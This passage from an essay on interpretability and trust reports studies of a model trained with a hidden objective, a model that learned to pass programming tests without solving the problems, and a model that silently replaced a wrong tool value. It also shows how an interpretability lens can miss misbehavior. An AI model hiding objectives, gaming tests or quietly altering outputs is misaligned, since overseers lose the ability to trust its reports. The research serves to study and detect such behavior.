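Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. At the start of each answer, the words "reward" and "bias" were in the lens's top 25, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. A user could not have used a correct answer of 391 to tell the two models apart.

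However, the researchers already knew the hidden objective. The two words appeared among unremarkable ones such as "assistant" and "chat", and someone who didn't know the objective might not have noticed them. The result is therefore better evidence that traces of an objective exist inside the model than that an auditor would recognize them.

Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by passing tests without solving the problem. On 40 ordinary programming requests, the researchers counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the lens's list. They found many when the model began its reply with "I", and almost none in a comparison model. But the words were already common earlier in training, when the model had read documents about cheating but had not yet practiced it. The words may therefore partly reflect what the model had read rather than what it was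 about to do.

The lens has also revealed things in models that nobody had tampered with. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors gave the model a task in which a tool returned a wrong value. The model replaced it with the correct one without saying so. A test that scored only the final value would count this as a success, but the correct output would have misled someone who needed to know whether the tool worked. The lens's list contained "secret" just after the wrong value appeared. This is a single case that the researchers chose to describe, so it doesn't show how often the lens detects such behavior.

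### Internal evidence needs a record too

A skeptic can make the same reduction claim about the lens itself. People trust it because the exchanges changed answers as expected and because it found objectives that researchers had planted. Both reasons rest on how the lens has behaved, so trust in internal evidence is also extrinsic.

Some interpretability tools have also failed basic tests. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues examined tools that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer. They scrambled what the network had learned, which should have changed the highlighted areas completely. With some tools, the highlighting hardly changed. Those tools were largely tracing outlines in the image, which looked like sensible explanations because the outlines matched the objects.

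In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported a similar illusion in BERT, an older language model. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated one part of the network. In one collection of text, these sentences seemed to share a clear theme, but in another they seemed to share a different one. A researcher who had used only the first collection would have described that part of the network confidently but wrongly.

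A reading can mislead even when the pattern it shows is present. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks on Spanish passages, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens's list for every task. The researchers then replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
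| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

In the last task, the researchers had put a French sentence into the passage. The model must have used something other than the pattern labeled "Spanish" to write Spanish, though someone who had read only the list would naturally have assumed it used that pattern. The same division appeared across eight passages.

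The lens can also miss information that a model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a fixed-width text, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens's list. Changing the patterns for the numbers didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and changing their patterns changed the answer. The patterns the lens picks out account for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal states. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practiced form of misbehavior might not pass through these patterns, so an auditor who sees no suspicious words can't conclude that nothing is wrong.

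Different tools can give different results on the same model. An older method, the logit lens, skips the averaging step and reads the middle layers as if they were the last one. It turned up neither "reward" nor "bias" in the model with the hidden objective, so an auditor who had used only that tool in 2025 might have declared the model harmless.

### Errors that don't coincide

Internal evidence does depend on a track record, as the skeptic says, but two imperfect sources can be more reliable together than either is alone if each catches some cases the other misses. Suppose a model's self-explanations fail to mention a hidden influence 30% of the time, and a tool that examines the model's internals misses it 40% of the time. If the failures are independent, both miss it in only 12% of cases. If the tool misses every influence that the explanations miss, both miss it in 30% of cases, and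 someone who already reads the explanations gains nothing from the tool.

There is some reason to expect the lens to fail independently, because researchers calculate it from the network with a fixed formula and nobody trains it to sound convincing. A model that has learned to describe itself falsely may still have traces of the truth in its internal states, as the model with the hidden objective did.

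But the lens isn't fully independent of the model's output, because it detects words the model tends to produce. If a model can't express an influence in words, its self-explanation will omit it and the lens may miss it too. Gurnee and colleagues also found that training can affect both a model's output and the lens's results. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful ethical reflections when interrupted mid-task with a question. Afterwards, its behavior improved on tasks without interruptions, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in the lens's list. When the researchers removed the patterns for those words, most of the improvement disappeared.

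In that experiment, the words had become part of what guided the model's behavior, which is good news. But it means training a model to describe itself well may change what the lens finds. Developers who do this would have to check, as these researchers did, that the new patterns affect what the model does. Otherwise the explanation and the lens could give the same false reassurance.

Internal evidence has another advantage over a record of answers. Someone who knows the mechanism can predict what will happen in conditions nobody has tried, as the tester could with the machine that adds by columns. To test how widely such predictions hold, the researchers took 16 kinds of questions, such as those about a country's capital, language or continent, and replaced the model's pattern for one item with its pattern for another, such as France with China. If the model uses a single pattern for France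 in all these questions, the same replacement should change the capital it gives from Paris to Beijing and the language from French to Chinese.

The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchange. That is far better than guessing, but it would be a poor basis for trusting a medical device. Exchanges worked best for countries, whose patterns were already strong in the model's internal states, and badly for number words, whose patterns were weak. So the researchers had some indication of when to rely on their predictions. Compact proofs can guarantee a result, but so far only for tiny networks.

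These predictions also assume that models resemble each other, but a tool that works on one model may not work on the next. The evidence is still narrow, because most of it comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, reports reproducing a small example on an openly available model. Outsiders can't do that with a model whose internals are private, so a hospital that uses one would have to rely on the developer's account of what the lens showed.

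Even so, internal evidence could help the hospital with its new scanner. Suppose specialists find that the diagnosis depends on the edge of a shadow, and that altering the network's internal representation of overall brightness doesn't change the diagnosis. If the new scanner produces brighter images with equally sharp edges, the old test results probably still apply. If it blurs some edges, the hospital knows to test those scans first. It should also test some of the brighter scans, in case the specialists missed something.

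## Whether readers' trust follows the reasoning or its appearance

Specialists may know that a diagnostic system bases its diagnosis on the edge of a shadow in a scan, but this can support a doctor's trust only if she knows it too. A doctor who reads the system's explanations may trust it because they are long or sound confident, or because she already agreed with its answers. Asking her how much she trusts the system won't reveal why she trusts it.

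### Changing the system and measuring trust again

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues proposed a test of whether trust is warranted. Researchers measure people's trust in a system, change how trustworthy the system really is, and measure the trust again. They might damage the system, improve its predictions or replace it with an oracle that is always right. The more people's trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

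Suppose doctors accept 85% of a system's diagnoses. Engineers then secretly damage the system, lowering its accuracy from 90% to 70%, and a month later the doctors accept 65% of its diagnoses. Some of their trust was warranted, because it fell when the system got worse. But if the doctors noticed only that more diagnoses were wrong, their trust was extrinsic, however carefully they had read the explanations.

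One can adapt the test to trust from explanations by changing the system's reasoning without changing its answers. Suppose a second version ignores the shadow and reads a label that a technician has put on the scan, and both versions give the same diagnosis for every scan in the experiment. If the second version's explanations mention the label, doctors who follow the reasoning should trust it less. In a harder test, the explanations still describe the shadow. A doctor who only reads them can't detect the change, so her trust will stay the same although the reasoning has become worthless. A doctor who covers the label and runs the system again could discover that the diagnosis depends on it.

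Whether trust follows a system's reasoning depends on how often changes in the reasoning show up in its explanations and how often readers respond to them. If 60% of the changes show up and readers respond to half of those, their trust will reflect only 30% of the changes. Hint tests and similar experiments examine how often an influence on the system shows up in its explanations. Experiments on how readers respond have usually changed the explanation without changing the system.

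### Empty and misleading explanations

In a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason and 94% if the researcher mentioned being in a rush. But 93% also agreed if the researcher gave needing to make copies as the reason, which applies to anyone using a photocopier.

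Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in software. Thirty people used a mobile app to plan a diet for their mother, whom the researchers described as wanting to lose weight and disliking salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the app used her age, weight and height to calculate her calorie needs, and saw how certain its recommendations were.

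Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the group with empty explanations and all ten in the group with informative ones. Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad the app recommended for lunch, while nobody in the group without explanations did.

The information did make some difference. Six of the ten people in the informative group strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three of the ten in the empty group, but it is hard to conclude more from such small groups. The researchers had also only simulated the recommendations, so even the informative explanations described a process that didn't exist, and trust in them was no more warranted than trust in the empty ones.

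Professional users can make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted incomes from American census data and one of two tools for interpreting it. They had planted faults in the data. For instance, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Four participants noticed this problem, and only one noticed that federal employees appeared under three different names. Six participants had a model simple enough to plot as a separate curve for each factor, so a readable model doesn't guarantee that its readers will find its faults.

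The study also surveyed 197 data scientists, few of whom could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Participants leaned toward deploying a model despite noticing something suspicious, even when the researchers had given them nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists did this less.

Readers who attend to an explanation's content can still misplace their trust if that content is misleading. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a classifier that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or commit a crime if released on bail. They asked 41 law students whether the students would trust the classifier enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the classifier's actual rules or one of three simplified rule sets that served as explanations.

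| Factors in the rules that students saw | Same prediction as the classifier | Students who trusted the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rules, with race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four factors | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with past jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

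Each percentage is based on about ten students, but the differences are very large. All three explanations scored well on fidelity, the share of cases in which an explanation's rules give the same prediction as the classifier. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead people. Suppose that everybody under 40 in a town rents, everybody else owns a home, and a bank there refuses applicants under 40. The explanation "It refuses renters" would match all the bank's decisions in that town, but it would hide the age discrimination. Anyone relying on it would wrongly expect the bank to accept a 30-year-old homeowner.

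Unlike many of the app's users, the law students responded sensibly to what they read. They had said beforehand that race and gender should play no part, and most refused to trust the classifier when an explanation included those factors. They misplaced their trust because two of the explanations left the factors out. When six other students could explore different explanations of the same classifier, only one trusted it.

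The appearance of an explanation can also make people trust a system too little. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image recognition experiment in which participants underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a person, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. Although they misjudged its past accuracy, they may have had reason to be somewhat cautious about its future answers. For example, a program that recognizes spiders by their webs deserves less trust on new photographs than its record suggests.

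### Which sentence led to which

A chain of thought leaves much more to interpretation than a list of rules. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. (The same three researchers helped write the paper that compares a model to a forgetful person at a whiteboard.)

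They had two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 grade-school math problems, and both solved all of them. To find out whether a target sentence depended on an earlier one, the researchers deleted the earlier sentence, kept all the others and had the model write the target again. The target *t* depends on the earlier sentence *c* if

*M*(question, all sentences before *t*) ≉ *M*(question, all sentences before *t* except *c*)

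where *M* gives the model's next sentence and ≉ means that the two results differ in meaning. The models always chose the most probable next token, so chance could not cause a difference. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the cases in between.

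Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the one whose deletion had changed the target. As a hint, they could see how the changed target began. The best scorers earned a bonus.

Participants were right 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The best score was 48% and the worst 12%. Accuracy did not differ significantly with scientific background, experience with AI or time spent on a question. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The second score is worse than guessing, which suggests that they chose wrong answers because those answers seemed plausible.

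In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although an earlier sentence that restated the problem, including the 60 meters, looks like the obvious choice. When the researchers deleted the "Hmm" remark, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find".

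This example suggests a milder conclusion than what Levy and colleagues call a universal failure to infer the model's process. The model could still read the 60 meters in the question, so it didn't need the deleted restatement. Deleting a remark about going step by step may change the next sentence without changing how the model solves the problem. A participant who chose the restatement was wrong about the effect of deleting it, but may have been right about which fact the calculation used. The problems were also easy, and models tend to depend less on their written steps in easy tasks.

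A comparison published in September 2026 used a measure closer to what a user cares about. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped a model at every step of its reasoning and had it finish 50 times from each point. They then calculated

importance of a step = P(original answer, after the step) − P(original answer, before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning included two remarks that it might have made an error. The remarks look about equally important, but one had no effect on the probability, while the other, which uncovered a wrong sign in a point's position, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

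Only 1.8% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, wrote on a set of mathematics problems changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues asked language models, not people, to find these steps from the text. The best untrained judge scored about one-ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements.

Training helped much more when the final answer was wrong. In wrong solutions, 55% to 60% of the steps that trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were actually important, which is close to the best achievable result. In correct solutions, only 8% to 16% were, although about 72% was achievable. This may be partly because a model often makes up a wrong answer at the very end, which is easy to spot.

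As Du and colleagues point out, this measure can also assign zero importance to a step that is essential to the argument, because the model was certain to reach the same answer anyway. A good reader would still see that the step is essential. So both studies show that it is hard to tell from the text how the argument affects the model, not that readers misunderstand the argument itself. Intrinsic trust requires understanding the model's true reasoning.

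Du and colleagues also found a case that resembles the harder version of the adapted trust test. They asked a small model for 100 moral judgments, with and without a hint about the answer, and the model wrote out its reasoning each time. Without the hint, 58% of its chains of thought contained at least one step that by itself mattered much to the answer. With the hint, only 15% did.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

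A reader judging an AI's answer mainly needs help accepting it if it is right and rejecting it if it is wrong. Explanations can increase trust without providing that help. Suppose half of a system's answers are wrong. Without explanations, readers accept 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, so they judge 60% of all answers correctly. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. They trust the system more but judge only 57.5% of its answers correctly.

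An experiment to test whether readers' trust follows the reasoning or its appearance needs plenty of wrong answers and a penalty for accepting them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a design with both. Each participant judges eight answers, four of them wrong, and loses 25 cents of a possible bonus for each mistake. Some participants see the model's reasoning, some see a summary of it, and others see arguments both for and against the answer. The penalty is small, but most older studies asked people about their trust without making them risk anything.

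In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how 800 people responded to faults in reasoning about moral situations. They planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in chains of thought from models that process both pictures and text. Participants often trusted the reasoning if they agreed with its conclusion, even when it was flawed. A confident tone made them scrutinize the reasoning less but hardly changed how much they said they trusted it, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the effect of tone.

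Readers sometimes notice a flaw and trust the system less. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants thought aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT, and one trusted it less because it answered simple questions inconsistently. A reader can spot a contradiction without knowing much about the subject, but many wrong explanations don't contain one. In the experiment that followed, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

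### Trust as less monitoring

Ferrario and Loi look at people's behavior rather than what they say about their trust. If trust is reliance with little monitoring, a hospital can measure it by how often doctors check a system's answers. On this account, explanations foster trust only if they both justify believing the system is trustworthy and, through that belief, lead people to monitor it less.

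Two doctors may trust a system to the same degree when only one of them has a justification. One checks it less because she has used it many times, learned its error patterns and discussed its internal logic with its engineers. The other checks it just as little because her colleagues like it or because it is easy to use.

Ferrario and Loi give two reasons for denying that explanations do this for the person using the system. Developers can measure a system's reliability without explanations, and using an explanation to examine an answer is itself a form of monitoring. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with a system about a skin lesion but hesitates to overrule it because it is more accurate than she is on average. An explanation tool then shows that the pixels that most influenced the system's answer were far from the lesion, so she follows her own judgment. The explanation makes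 the doctor and the system more reliable together, but it does so by leading her to monitor the system more.

They also consider a patient who trusts a system because its developers used explanations to find and fix its faults. They reply that tests of the improved system would justify the trust, so the explanations would no longer be needed.

Most explanations that users read today probably don't meet this standard. When people read GPT-4's explanations before predicting its answers, their confidence rose far more than their accuracy. Confidence gained this way would not give a doctor a good reason to stop checking a system.

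However, an explanation can justify less monitoring if reading it replaces a slower check. In the invented audit of 1,000 diagnoses, 160 had bad explanations, and these included 70 of the 100 errors. Suppose a doctor needs one minute to read an explanation and 20 minutes to review a case fully. Reviewing every case would take 20,000 minutes, while reading every explanation and reviewing only the cases with bad ones would take 4,200. If the hospital can tolerate the 30 errors it would miss, the explanations justify much less monitoring, but that justification comes from the audit.

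Other researchers design explanations to help people monitor a system. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning text that a model writes to help users verify and correct its answers. The experiment measured how often users correctly judged whether an answer was right, and how often their feedback on a wrong answer led to a correct one. An explanation could do well on both measures without giving users a reason to check the model's answers less.

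### Unwarranted in practice, but not impossible

These experiments are good evidence that much of the trust people place in explanations is unwarranted, but they don't show that warranted intrinsic trust is impossible. If 80 people without medical training did little better than chance at finding fractures on X-rays, that wouldn't show that fractures are invisible on X-rays. Education and familiarity with AI didn't help Levy's participants, but a physics degree wouldn't help people much in reading X-rays either. Du's judges improved considerably with training, at least on wrong solutions, so the text contains some information that readers could learn to find. Their poor results on correct solutions suggest that other information may not be in the text.

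The bail experiment suggests how intrinsic trust could be warranted. Of the students who saw rules about jail terms and missed court dates but not race or gender, 88% trusted the classifier. Their trust was unwarranted because the classifier used different rules. But the explanation was a working set of rules that a court could use as its classifier, and the students would presumably trust that classifier about as much. If someone later added race and gender to it, those factors would appear in the rules on the page, and most students would probably stop trusting it, as the group that saw the original classifier's rules did. Their trust would then follow the system's reasoning. The students wouldn't have to read more carefully than they did in the experiment, but they would need good reason to believe that the court was using the rules on the page.
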